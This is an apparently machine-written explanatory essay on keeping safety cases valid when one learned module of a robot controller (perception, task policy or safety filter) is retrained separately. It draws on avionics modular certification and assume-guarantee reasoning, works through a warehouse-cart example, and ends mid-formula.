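# Component-level safety assurance when learned modules are retrained separately

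## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to retrain one module?

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies in aerospace, defence and rail write them, often for a regulator, and engineers have begun to write them for machines whose controllers learn from data. Many of those controllers consist of several learned modules, which developers can train, test and replace separately. A robot might have one network that interprets camera images, another that chooses how to move, and a third that blocks dangerous movements. Developers rarely have reason to retrain all of them at once. Separate retraining means changing one module's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) while leaving the other modules' parameters unchanged. The existing safety case then covers a combination of modules that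 the developers no longer run.

### Claims, argument and evidence

ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for its project teams, uses Defence Standard 00-056's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of ...", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003) says that a safety case needs evidence to support the argument and an argument to explain the evidence. Kelly had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of failure analysis and almost nothing on how the analysis related to the safety objectives. The definition specifies the application and environment because almost anything, even a house brick, is dangerous in the wrong use. A safety case therefore has to state its scope, including which version of the system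 it covers.

The argument is usually structured as a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top. Engineers split that claim into smaller ones, and split those again, until each is narrow enough for a test result or an analysis to support it directly. In Kelly's example of an industrial press, the top claim is that the control logic is free of faults. One of the five claims beneath it is that, past a certain point in the cycle, the press can close unintentionally only if a component fails. A fault tree and tests aimed at that hazard support this claim.

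With learned modules, some branches of the tree end in a neural network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) follows one such branch for a self-driving car. The car must deal safely with pedestrians at crossings, so from 50 metres away its object detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct positions. That requires every box the network draws around a pedestrian to be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person. An engineer can check this last requirement against labelled images.

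Hawkins and colleagues confine their method to the learned component. The component's safety argument rests on the assumption that someone has correctly derived its requirements from those of the system, and the safety case for the whole car has to justify that assumption. Under ASEMS, project teams should likewise reconcile any separate sub-system safety cases with the system's own case, so that somebody has checked the assumptions. Engineers call a module's guarantee, together with the assumptions it rests on, a contract. Replacing another part of the system can break one of these assumptions even if nobody changes the module that relies on it.

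### Why a controller is harder to assure than a classifier

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in simulation. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes the training loop. At each timestep, the controller receives an observation of the current state, such as position and speed, and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state, and a reward function scores that state. The learning algorithm records these steps and uses them to adjust the controller so that it earns more reward over time.

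The controller follows a policy, written $\pi$, which maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. Two functions measure how good a policy is. The state-value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ gives the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards under $\pi$, usually with later rewards counting for less. The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ gives the same total when the controller first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The superscript names the policy because the same state can have different values under different policies.

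A controller influences which states it encounters next, whereas an image classifier has no influence on which picture comes next. If the physics of the machine is $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$ and the action is $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, then the starting state and the policy together determine every later state. If there is some randomness, they determine how often the machine visits each state. Two policies may deliver goods equally well even though one keeps the machine in the middle of the aisle and the other keeps it close to the shelves.

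As evidence, a test result describes a policy's behaviour only in the states where it was tested. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 timesteps in hazardous zones. In 500 trials with random starting positions, it reached the goal 60.8% of the time and averaged about 15.5 timesteps in the zones. In 250 trials that began 0.2 to 0.3 metres from an obstacle, the same policy reached the goal 57.6% of the time and averaged about 23.5 timesteps in the zones, failing both requirements. Imrie and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning is more closely tied to the behaviour of the whole system than supervised learning is, so the safety requirements for the learned controller overlap with those for the system.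 For their vehicle, the two sets were identical. This overlap makes it harder to assure the controller as a separate part.

### Safety filters and the Simplex arrangement

Because a trained policy is hard to verify, designers often place a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter checks each action proposed by this policy, called the task policy, and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, divide the filter into a monitor that assesses the proposed action, a backup policy that can take over, and an intervention rule that determines what reaches the motors.

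A state is unsafe if a collision has become unavoidable, even if it hasn't happened yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which no action can save. A safe set contains only states from which suitable actions can avoid failure forever. A car that can brake at one unit of deceleration can stop within distance $d$ only if its speed $v$ satisfies $v^2 \le 2d$, so at two units from the wall its speed can be at most two. A backup policy that brakes less hard can protect fewer states, so the safe set that a filter can rely on depends on the backup policy as well as the machine.

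The oldest filter of this kind is the Simplex architecture, and its inventors built it with replacement in mind. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, were writing about factories and defence systems that kept outdated software because an upgrade might bring the plant down. Their remedy was to let a trusted controller stand guard over an untrusted one. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller has to keep balanced upright, and invited members of the audience to rewrite the control software and put bugs in it. The changes could improve the control but not degrade it. In the notation of Hamilton and colleagues, slightly simplified, the rule is

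$$
u(s) = \begin{cases} u_{\text{task}}(s) & \text{if the predicted next state lies in the safe set} \\ u_{\text{backup}}(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

Versions differ in what happens after the trusted controller takes over. In the traditional design, it keeps control permanently. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) allows control to return to the untrusted neural controller, which is retrained online with the trusted controller as a backup. More recently, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes this arrangement as the runtime layer for physical systems with learned parts.

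In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a filter of this type, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the untrusted controller in this case. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, conclude that such a filter need not depend on how the primary controller works, and that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when that controller changes.

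If that lesson held everywhere, retraining the task policy separately would cause no difficulty. Hsu and colleagues prove that the system stays safe under every possible task policy, including ones that nobody has trained yet, if three conditions hold. First, the monitor may pass an action only if, for every disturbance in an assumed range, the action leads to a state from which the backup policy can keep the system safe forever. Second, the intervention rule must block every action that fails this check, as long as the backup policy's own action would pass it. Third, the system must start in a state that passes.

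### When the filter is learned too

Meeting the first condition exactly takes a lot of computation. The standard numerical method computes, for every state, how close to failure the system will come under the best possible control and the worst disturbance. Hsu and colleagues put its practical limit at about six continuous state variables. A robot that works from camera images far exceeds that limit, so developers train a substitute.

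The usual substitute for the monitor is a safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains one in the same way as an ordinary action-value function, with failure in the place of reward. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, combine such a critic with a learned backup policy. Their critic approximates

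$$
Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],
$$

where $c$ is 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 if not, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that policy $\pi$ takes there, and $\gamma$ is a discount that gives distant failures less weight. When the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, the backup policy acts instead, and its own training consists of pushing that estimate down. The method traded task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best earlier method in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

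The policy $\pi$ in this formula is the combined task and backup policy that drives the robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on data from this combination because the task policy never acts unfiltered. The risk that the critic estimates therefore depends partly on the task policy. The exact method does not depend on the task policy, because it assumes the best possible control from the next step on. Hsu and colleagues write that filters that rely on neural critics have proved useful in practice but "come with no guarantees".

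Other components can also be learned. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) allow the backup controller to be an unverified neural network and compensate with checks while the system runs. A learned monitor is any trained function that watches the system and raises an alarm. A safety critic is one kind, and another watches the inputs and flags camera images unlike those in the training data.

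### A warehouse cart

Suppose a cart carries goods through a warehouse where people also work. A perception network uses camera images to estimate the cart's position, its speed, and its distance to nearby people and shelves. The task policy uses these estimates to propose a speed and a steering angle. A safety filter then scores the proposal with a safety critic, which uses the same estimates. If the score is acceptable, the proposal goes to the motors; otherwise, a backup policy stops the cart in a clear spot.

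Each of the three modules has a version number, and a release is identified by these numbers in the order perception, task policy, filter. The critic and the backup policy share the filter's number because the developers train them together. The first release is 1, 1, 1. The top claim of its safety case is that the cart hits people or shelves in this building at no more than an agreed rate. The claims below support this top claim.

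| Part of the cart | Claim in the safety case for 1, 1, 1 | What prompts retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Perception network | Its distance estimates stay within a stated error on the images the cart meets | A new camera |
| Task policy | The critic rejects no more than a stated share of its proposals | New routes |
| Safety critic | It misses no more than a stated share of the dangerous proposals it receives | New near-miss data |
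| Backup policy | It stops the cart without a collision from the states in which it takes over | New near-miss data |

A fifth claim belongs to no single module: if the other four hold, the collision rate stays within the agreed limit.

The three reasons for retraining arise on different schedules. The camera changes when the supplier discontinues the old model, perhaps once every several years. Routes change whenever the warehouse manager moves the shelving. Near misses accumulate slowly, and the developers wait until they have enough to justify a training run. Retraining every module each time would mean replacing an already tested filter when only the shelving had moved, so the developers retrain only the affected module.

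Now the manager opens a new aisle, and the developers train task policy 2. The cart runs versions 1, 2, 1. The perception network and the filter are unchanged and give the same output for the same input. But three of the claims in the table also refer to something outside the module: the images the cart encounters, the proposals the critic receives, and the states in which the backup policy takes over. The new task policy affects all three. The developers gathered their evidence while task policy 1 was driving, so a claim may still be true even though the old tests no longer show it. The developers therefore have to settle which of the five claims still hold for versions 1, 2, 1, and which of the old test results still count as evidence for them. The same two questions arise for 2, 1, 1 after a new camera and for 1, 1, 2 after a new filter.

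## How does certified engineering limit the work when one part changes?

Aircraft engineers faced the cart developers' problem long before controllers contained neural networks. An aircraft's software changes many times over decades of service, and after each change engineers must work out which of the old evidence still counts. *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, written by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues on behalf of a consortium of aerospace companies, reported that the cost of certifying a change depended on the size of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification. The consortium wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

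### Why regulators certified whole aircraft

Commercial aircraft traditionally gave each software function, such as the autopilot, its own computer. *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) explains that the computers in this federated arrangement shared little, so faults rarely spread, and engineers could develop the certification case for each function more or less independently. But every function needed its own redundant hardware, and the functions could do little together. Manufacturers therefore moved towards integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share one fault-tolerant computer. A faulty function can then overwrite another's memory or take its processor time, even if the two have no connection in the design.

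Regulators certified the airplane as a whole under either arrangement, and Rushby uses Concorde's tyres to explain why. In normal operation, the tyres affect the rest of the aircraft through the forces between wheel and runway and the heat they give off once the undercarriage retracts. An engineer working from those two interfaces would check the tyres' strength, durability and wet grip. But a disintegrating tyre can also puncture the fuel tanks in the wing, and no interface covers that. The hazard might not exist on another aircraft, so engineers have to examine the tyres and the aircraft together to find it. Rushby concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible, and narrows the aim to software functions that share computing resources within a given aircraft.

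### Guarantees for parts that have failed

The software that controls an engine interacts with the software that controls its thrust reverser, so certifying either one requires some knowledge of the other. Rushby proposes certifying each one using only assumptions about the other, and then showing that the other satisfies them. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. It is circular, and it needs a carefully stated rule to be sound.

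Computer scientists had used the method to verify that a system works correctly. Certification also has to show that nothing goes badly wrong when a part has failed. The thrust reverser's assumptions about the engine controller must therefore cover how the controller behaves after a failure. For example, the reverser may normally use sensor data from the controller, but it has to check that the data are recent and intact, and do something safe if they stop arriving.

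Each function then has a normal guarantee and one or more weaker ones for when something has failed. Rushby ranks them by level, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for weaker guarantees, and ranks internal faults by severity in the same way. Let $g(X)$ be the level of guarantee that function $X$ delivers and $f(X)$ the severity of its own faults. For every level $i$, engineers must show that

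$$
f(X) \le i \ \text{ and } \ g(Y) \le i \ \text{ for every } Y \text{ that interacts with } X \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(X) \le i .
$$

This condition rules out a cycle in which a failure in one function weakens a second function's guarantee, which then further weakens the first function's guarantee.

The condition covers only what passes between functions through their interfaces. A failed function might also corrupt another's private memory or block its communications. Engineers can't rely on a failed function to limit its own damage, so the protection, called partitioning, has to come from outside the functions. In the federated arrangement, separate computers provided it physically. In integrated avionics, the shared computing platform has to enforce it, and Rushby assigns most of this task to the data bus that connects the parts. With partitioning in place, a faulty function can harm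 the others only by sending them bad data or by doing its own job badly.

Partitioning also makes parts easier to combine. In *Beyond Integration*, Rushby says that getting car engines and gearboxes from different plants to work together typically took months, but took a few hours on a bus of this kind. Rushby offers this as an anecdote about integration effort, so it is weak evidence about safety.

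### Splitting the safety case in the same way

*Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction* (Kelly, 2001) applies the idea to the safety case itself. It divides the argument into argument modules that follow the structure of the system as far as possible, with extra ones for matters that belong to no single part, such as interactions. Each argument module has a public interface that lists the claims others may rely on, the evidence, the context, and any claims that need support from elsewhere. The remaining claims stay private, so their owner can rework them without consulting anyone.

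Context means the assumptions and limits under which an argument holds, and all of it has to be public. If one argument assumes an operating temperature of 10 to 20°C and another assumes 20 to 30°C, each may be sound, but the safety case for a system that relies on both holds only at 20°C.

Engineers combine two argument modules by matching the claims one needs with the claims the other publishes. They check that the contexts and evidence are consistent and that every cross-reference leads to something that exists. They record the result in a safety case contract, which, unlike a module's contract, describes how one argument supports another.

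When a part changes, engineers compare its new argument with the recorded contract. If the argument still supports the same public claims in the same context, the other arguments can stay as they are. Kelly illustrates this with two applications, A and B, on a shared computer:

- If programmers rewrite A but it still meets its obligations, only the argument for A needs revision.
- If A now interacts with B differently, the argument about interactions needs revision too.
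- If programmers change how the computer manages memory, every argument may need revision.

In a larger example, changing one application requires updating one argument module and leaves 13 others unchanged, provided that its interface stays the same. Kelly got this count by inspecting a proposed structure, not by measuring work on an aircraft.

Task policy 2 on the warehouse cart belongs with the second case because it changes the proposals that the critic receives, although it resembles the first in taking the same inputs and producing proposals in the same format.

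### What the avionics industry found when it tried this

The consortium was the Industrial Avionics Working Group, whose members included BAE Systems and AgustaWestland. The UK Ministry of Defence paid it to write a modular safety case for the mission computer software of an aircraft the ministry was buying. Another team wrote a conventional safety case at the same time, so the aircraft project risked little if the experiment failed.

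The later version of the group's process has eight steps. Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat applied the main ones to the fuel gauge system of a Scania truck in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*. If the gauge reads too high, the truck may stop without warning, and its power steering and brakes may fail.

Engineers first predict how the system will change over its life. They then divide the software into blocks whose boundaries should contain those changes, and give each block its own argument module. Jaradat and colleagues used one block to estimate the fuel level and another to turn on a warning when the level falls below 7% of the tank's capacity.

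In the third step, engineers write the argument for each block. To do this, they need the block's dependency-guarantee relationships, which pair each guarantee with everything it depends on. Such a relationship is equivalent to a module's contract. For example, the warning block guarantees a low-fuel signal if it receives the fuel level, two data ports are available, and the estimation block is correctly configured. In the fourth step, engineers join the arguments by matching one block's dependencies to another's guarantees. The warning block depends on the fuel level, which the estimation block guarantees if it receives the sensor reading, and so on down the chain. The group calls each match a dependency-guarantee contract.

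In the last four steps, which begin when a change arrives, engineers assess its impact, reconstruct the affected argument modules, reintegrate them, and appraise the whole safety case. Jaradat and colleagues imagined Scania adding a display of the distance left before the tank is empty. To stay within the existing time and memory budgets, the engineers would merge the warning block into the estimation block. The change would affect six items in three of the five argument modules, including the warning block's entire argument and the tests of the internal interfaces.

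Jaradat and colleagues had to supply part of the method for finding those items, because the group's guidance included the results of an impact analysis but no detailed instructions for doing one. They label each piece of evidence with its own version number and the versions of everything used to produce it. A program can then flag any test that used an outdated input. On the cart, this would work only if the record of the critic's test listed task policy 1 as an input. If the record listed only the critic's version, the program would not flag the test when task policy 2 replaced task policy 1.

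Fenn and colleagues concluded that a modular safety case was feasible for the mission computer, but the engineers had identified the dependencies by hand, working backwards from existing design documents. Fenn and colleagues considered this adequate for the level of assurance the argument needed, but thought a riskier system would require a more formal method. The trial also stopped before the engineers changed the system and redid only the affected parts of the safety case, which was the step that was supposed to save money. The process for that step was still immature, so the trial provides no evidence that modular safety cases make changes cheaper.

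Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues found in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that Kelly's tabular format for safety case contracts had no place for the reasoning that connects one claim to another, so they replaced each table with a short argument. Checking that contexts were consistent was harder. They called it "extremely problematic" because teams that work separately describe their contexts in different terms, and the descriptions almost never match directly. In one of their examples, an application needs the computer to block unplanned communication. The computer's argument includes this claim, but a restriction further down limits the evidence to two partitions, p and q. Unless the contract includes that restriction, the combined argument goes beyond the evidence.

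Few companies adopted the group's approach. In *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)*, Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020) still described industry uptake as slow.

### Tracing a change through the argument

Engineers must work out which claims in a safety case a change affects, whether or not the case is modular. Kelly and McDermid give a five-step procedure for this change impact analysis in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. Engineers recognise that something has challenged the safety case, identify which part of the argument it challenges, trace the knock-on effects, decide on a repair, and carry it out. The repair may damage another part of the safety case, in which case they repeat the steps.

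Kelly and McDermid's example is a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must respond in less than 5 seconds. Two pieces of evidence support the claim that it does. An analysis of the program code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. The engineers then learn that the analysis tool had a flaw, which undermines the 2.7-second figure and potentially the 5-second claim. The tests still support that claim with plenty of margin, so the engineers could accept the weakened safety argument or postpone repairing it. Kelly and McDermid consider it most effective to rerun the analysis with a corrected tool. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would update that figure and the 5-second claim would stand.

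A challenge to evidence spreads upwards to the claims that rely on it. A change of context also spreads downwards to every claim and piece of evidence below the point where it applies. Engineers trace these effects pessimistically, then decide which are harmless. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason for each decision that a change has no impact, because a wrong decision can hide further damage.

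A new task policy on the cart changes the filter's context, so the procedure correctly marks the critic's old test results as suspect, but only if somebody wrote "proposals from task policy 1" into the context. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge a related limit, which is that their argument diagrams record only some of the dependencies in a safety case. Engineers need other records to see, for instance, that one analysis used the results of another.

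### Parts built before anyone knows the vehicle

Car manufacturers buy many of their parts from suppliers who don't know which vehicle a part will end up in. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls such a part a safety element out of context. The supplier assumes safety requirements for the part and conditions in the surrounding vehicle, and develops the part to meet those requirements under those conditions. The manufacturer then checks every assumption against the actual vehicle. If an assumption is wrong, somebody has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

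The practice depends on a complete list of assumptions, which is hard to write. In *Deriving Safety Contracts to Support Architecture Design of Safety Critical Systems*, Sljivo, Jaradat and colleagues wrote a contract for an aircraft's wheel brakes, which had to respond within 10 milliseconds. The contract allows 4 milliseconds for the hydraulics, 4 for the control unit, 0.1 for the link between them and 1 for the emergency mode. It also specifies the computer and the compiler, two conditions their failure analysis had not produced. They had to add these because a change of compiler can alter the timing of every part. They argue that engineers can judge whether a contract is complete only against some reference, such as a failure analysis, which may itself be incomplete. They call it "slightly unrealistic" to expect contract checking to do most of a change impact analysis.

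Their remedy is to separate guarantees that hold wherever the part is used from guarantees that depend on its surroundings. A small, simple mechanism that checks the other parts' outputs needs few assumptions, so its guarantees can belong to the first group. The trusted controller in the Simplex architecture is a similar idea. A learned safety critic's guarantees would belong to the second group.

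When modules are retrained separately, the manufacturer also has to repeat its integration check more often. Suppose a supplier delivers the cart's perception network with a list of assumptions about lighting, speed and viewing distance. If the cart's developers then retrain the task policy, the cart may drive faster or closer to the shelves than the list allows, even though the supplier has delivered nothing new. The developers therefore have to check the list again after retraining any module that affects how the cart moves.

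### What regulators accept

Regulators have been wary of building a system's safety case from separate cases for its parts. In *Compositional Certification*, slides from about 2007, Rushby wrote that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed this approach. Because components might interact in unforeseen ways, regulators examined the whole system and the inside of every component. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified only airplanes, engines and propellers. It had what Rushby called weak mechanisms for reusing software components (the advisory circular AC 20-148), and the industry document DO-297 described how to certify integrated avionics in stages. The initial certification still covered the whole system.

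The FAA has since published AC 20-170, which recognises DO-297 as a way to get integrated avionics approved. A developer can have a module or an application accepted on its own and reuse that acceptance later, including after a change elsewhere. Approval to install the equipment still depends on an assessment in the particular aircraft. The guidance gives developers more credit for earlier work, but it falls short of Rushby's goal of certifying a system without looking inside its components.

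Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* describes a European railway signalling standard, CENELEC 50129, that allows a generic product to have its own safety case. The safety case for a new junction can refer to the existing one for the machine that moves the points, but it also has to show that the junction meets the conditions attached to the machine's safety case. Unlike the machine, which stays the same from one junction to the next, a network becomes a new product each time it is retrained.

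### Does a retrained network meet the conditions?

Rushby, Kelly and the working group wrote about conventional software. Retraining suits their methods well in one respect. The working group's process depends on predicting changes, and developers know in advance that they will retrain the cart's modules and roughly why, so they can draw the boundaries of the argument modules to fit. The methods also depend on each part having a specification and traceable requirements, on changes to it having bounded effects, and on the contracts covering all its interactions.

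The cart's developers can write a specification for each network, but part of it depends on things outside the network, such as the images the cart encounters. Rushby's weaker guarantees are harder to write because they require engineers to know how a part behaves when it fails. A broken sensor may stop sending data, which other parts can detect, but a network that receives an unfamiliar image usually still returns a number, on time and in the right format. The developers can add a monitor to detect such images, but if the monitor is also learned, they need to know how it fails too.

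In the truck, each requirement belongs to an identifiable piece of software, so an engineer who changes that piece can look up which requirements the change could affect. In the task policy, no identifiable group of parameters is responsible for slowing down near people. The developers can trace a requirement only to the network as a whole and to the relevant tests. Retraining therefore puts every claim about the network in doubt, and they have to rerun all of its tests.

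A change has bounded effects if engineers can say in advance how far it can move a result. In the reactor example, the gap between 2.7 and 5 seconds leaves room for a fairly large correction. Training the cart on new routes alters parameters that also determine how it drives on the old ones, and ordinary training doesn't limit how much that driving changes. The developers can impose limits from outside, such as a maximum speed, but limiting each action doesn't determine where the cart will be after a thousand actions.

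The condition on interactions holds within the computer but not in the physical world. Partitioning protects memory and processor time no matter what the program inside a partition does, so it works as well for a neural network as for an autopilot. If retraining changes only a standard network's parameters, it performs the same number of calculations per decision as before, so its time and memory budgets should still hold.

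Modules can also affect each other through the machine itself and its surroundings, which engineers call the plant. Rushby warns in both sets of slides that contracts must include assumptions about the plant, and cites the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4 without changing it. As Jaradat and colleagues recount, the software failed when converting a 64-bit number to 16 bits, and the rocket crashed about forty seconds after take-off. The number was too large because Ariane 5 flew a different path from Ariane 4 and gained horizontal speed faster.

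The cart's perception network is in the same position when the developers install task policy 2. The new policy doesn't access the network's memory, but it drives the cart closer to the shelves, which changes the images the network receives. Partitioning can't prevent this, because moving the cart is the task policy's job. To include this interaction in a contract, the developers would have to state which positions and speeds the old evidence covers and show that the cart stays within them under the new policy.

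## When does a module-by-module argument survive a replacement?

Splitting a safety case into modules saves work only if the evidence for one module remains valid when another changes. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which Rushby applied to avionics, has an exact rule for combining contracts. The rule's two-step proof shows what a replacement can break.

### The rule and its proof

Take two modules, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and a property $G$ that the whole system should have. If $M_1$ ensures $G$ whenever its surroundings satisfy an assumption $A$, and $M_2$ ensures $A$, then together they ensure $G$. With $\parallel$ for two modules running together, the rule is

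$$
\frac{M_1 \models (A \Rightarrow G) \qquad M_2 \models A}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models G}
$$

where the two statements above the line are the premises.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) applies the rule to a car that must stop within 3 seconds if a traffic light is red. $M_1$ is the braking system together with the car, and $M_2$ is a neural network that classifies camera images of the light. Condition $A$ is that the network outputs "red" whenever the light is red. Engineers can use conventional tools to show that the car stops in time if $A$ holds, but a separate analysis has to show that the network satisfies $A$.

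The rule holds because $M_2$ ensures $A$ in any system that contains it, and $M_1$ ensures $G$ in any system that satisfies $A$. The combined system therefore satisfies both $A$ and $G$. Nobody has to analyse the network and the car together, which would be hopeless because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ different values.

### Modules that rely on each other

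In this form of the rule, $M_2$ ensures $A$ without assuming anything, but the cart's modules depend on each other. Suppose the perception network's estimates are accurate only while the cart is at least half a metre from the shelves, and the task policy keeps the cart that far away only while the estimates are accurate. If the cart starts too close to a shelf, the estimates may be wrong, and the policy may then scrape the cart along the shelf without either module breaking its contract.

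*Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in a grid of nine traffic lights. Each light's contract is to keep its own junction clear as long as the neighbouring junctions are clear. If all nine junctions are congested, every light meets its contract but the traffic doesn't move.

The remedy is an induction over time. Let $D_t$ mean that the cart is at least half a metre from the shelves at step $t$, and let $E_t$ mean that the estimates are accurate at that step. The developers show that

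$$
D_0, \qquad D_t \Rightarrow E_t, \qquad (D_t \text{ and } E_t) \Rightarrow D_{t+1}.
$$

The cart starts far enough away for its first estimates to be accurate, and those estimates keep it far enough away at the next step. The same reasoning applies at every later step. If the developers retrain the task policy, they have to prove again that accurate estimates keep the cart far enough away. The statement about perception, $D_t \Rightarrow E_t$, which says that the estimates are accurate whenever the cart is far enough away, still holds.

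Learned modules usually meet their contracts only with some probability, and a single violation breaks the induction. Suppose the chance of a violation is at most 1 in 100,000 at each step, whatever happened before. An hour at ten decisions per second has 36,000 steps, so the chance of at least one violation within the hour can be as high as 30%. After a violation, the induction provides no assurance for the rest of the hour, though a collision doesn't necessarily follow. To cover that time, the developers would need weaker guarantees that apply after a failure, like those Rushby proposed for avionics.

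### Three conditions for replacing a module

Now suppose the developers replace $M_2$ with a retrained version, $M_2'$. The conclusion still follows if both premises remain true and the rule still describes the actual machine. That requires three things:

1. Somebody has shown that $M_2'$ itself ensures $A$.
2. The evidence for $M_1$ covers every partner that satisfies $A$, and not only $M_2$.
3. $A$ covers every way in which the modules affect each other, including through the states that the machine visits.

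The first requirement is the premise about $M_2$, applied to the new version. The second comes from the word "whenever" in the premise about $M_1$. A mathematical proof of that premise covers every partner at once, but tests usually don't, because they all ran with one particular partner.

The last requirement is that the modeled interface include the ways the real modules affect each other, because modules composed with $\parallel$ interact only through that interface. If the model leaves out the task policy's effect on the camera images, a proof that is valid for the model can still be wrong about the cart.

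*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in another field. It surveys algorithms that use fallible predictions for tasks such as caching and scheduling but keep a proven performance guarantee. When the prediction model is replaced, it concludes, a theorem still holds only if it covers arbitrary predictions or the new model satisfies all of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem about perfect safety filters meets the first condition because it holds for every possible task policy, whereas a learned filter has to rely on assumptions.

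### A worked example with the cart

The following numbers are invented. The safety case for the cart allows one failure per 100,000 decisions, where a failure is an unsafe action that reaches the motors. The contract for the task policy allows one unsafe proposal per 1,000 decisions. In tests, the filter missed 1% of the unsafe proposals from task policy 1. Multiplying these two rates gives one failure per 100,000 decisions, the most that the safety case allows.

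The developers then train task policy 2 for the new aisle. It makes half as many unsafe proposals, but they occur in the new aisle, where the safety critic had little training data and misses 10% of them.

| | Task policy 1 | Task policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe proposals | 1 in 1,000 decisions | 1 in 2,000 decisions |
| Share that the filter misses | 1% | 10% |
| Failures per 100,000 decisions | 1 | 5 |

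Task policy 2 easily passes the old test for task policies. The filter also passes its old test, which replays stored proposals from task policy 1. It misses 1% of those proposals, as it did before, because its parameters haven't changed. Yet the cart now fails five times as often.

The new policy satisfies $A$, the limit on unsafe proposals. But the filter's evidence had to cover every partner that satisfies $A$, and the 1% figure covered only one. A policy could make an unsafe proposal once in 1,000 decisions, always in the new aisle, and cause 10 failures per 100,000 decisions without violating its contract.

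It helps to write the failure rate as a sum over parts of the warehouse,

$$
\text{failure rate} = \sum_k u_k\, m_k ,
$$

where $u_k$ is the rate of unsafe proposals in part $k$ and $m_k$ is the share of them that the filter misses there. The old test measured a single average of the $m_k$, weighted by where task policy 1 made its unsafe proposals. Zhao and colleagues give a general form of this warning. When one component's output determines the next one's input, average bounds for each component are not enough, and each bound has to hold for every history that could have led to that input.

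One repair is a worst-case contract under which the filter misses at most 10% of unsafe proposals in any part of the warehouse. For the cart to stay within its limit of one failure per 100,000 decisions, the task policy could then make at most one unsafe proposal per 10,000. Task policy 2 would fail that test, so the developers would find the problem without running the two modules together. But task policy 1 would fail too, even though the cart stayed within its limit with that policy.

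The critic's worst-case miss rate also depends on how finely the developers divide the warehouse. A deterministic critic either catches a particular unsafe proposal every time or misses it every time, so its worst miss rate over individual proposals is either 0% or 100%. Unless the critic catches every unsafe proposal, the developers have to use averages over groups of proposals. Within a group, a new policy could then concentrate its unsafe proposals on the ones the critic misses.

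The other repair is to measure the filter again with task policy 2 driving, preferably in simulation. Collecting 300 unsafe proposals at a rate of 1 in 2,000 would take 600,000 decisions, or about 17 hours at ten decisions per second. The developers would notice the change because the filter would miss around 30 of these proposals, compared with 3 at the old rate. This approach is less pessimistic than assuming the worst case, but the result applies only to this pair of modules, so they would have to repeat the measurement for task policy 3.

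### Contracts between learned controllers

Kazemi and colleagues include the worst case when training controllers that run side by side, such as those for neighbouring traffic lights. Each contract is a regular language, meaning a set of event sequences that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. For a traffic light, the contract is that no more than 20 cars wait behind it at any point in the next 100 steps.

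They train each controller in a game against an opponent that determines what the neighbours do. The opponent can choose any behaviour that the neighbours' contracts allow, and it chooses the worst one for the controller. The controller observes its own state and a coarse description of its neighbours, such as whether a neighbouring light has fewer than 10 cars waiting, 10 to 20, or more. For two components with contracts $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$, Kazemi and colleagues prove that

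$$
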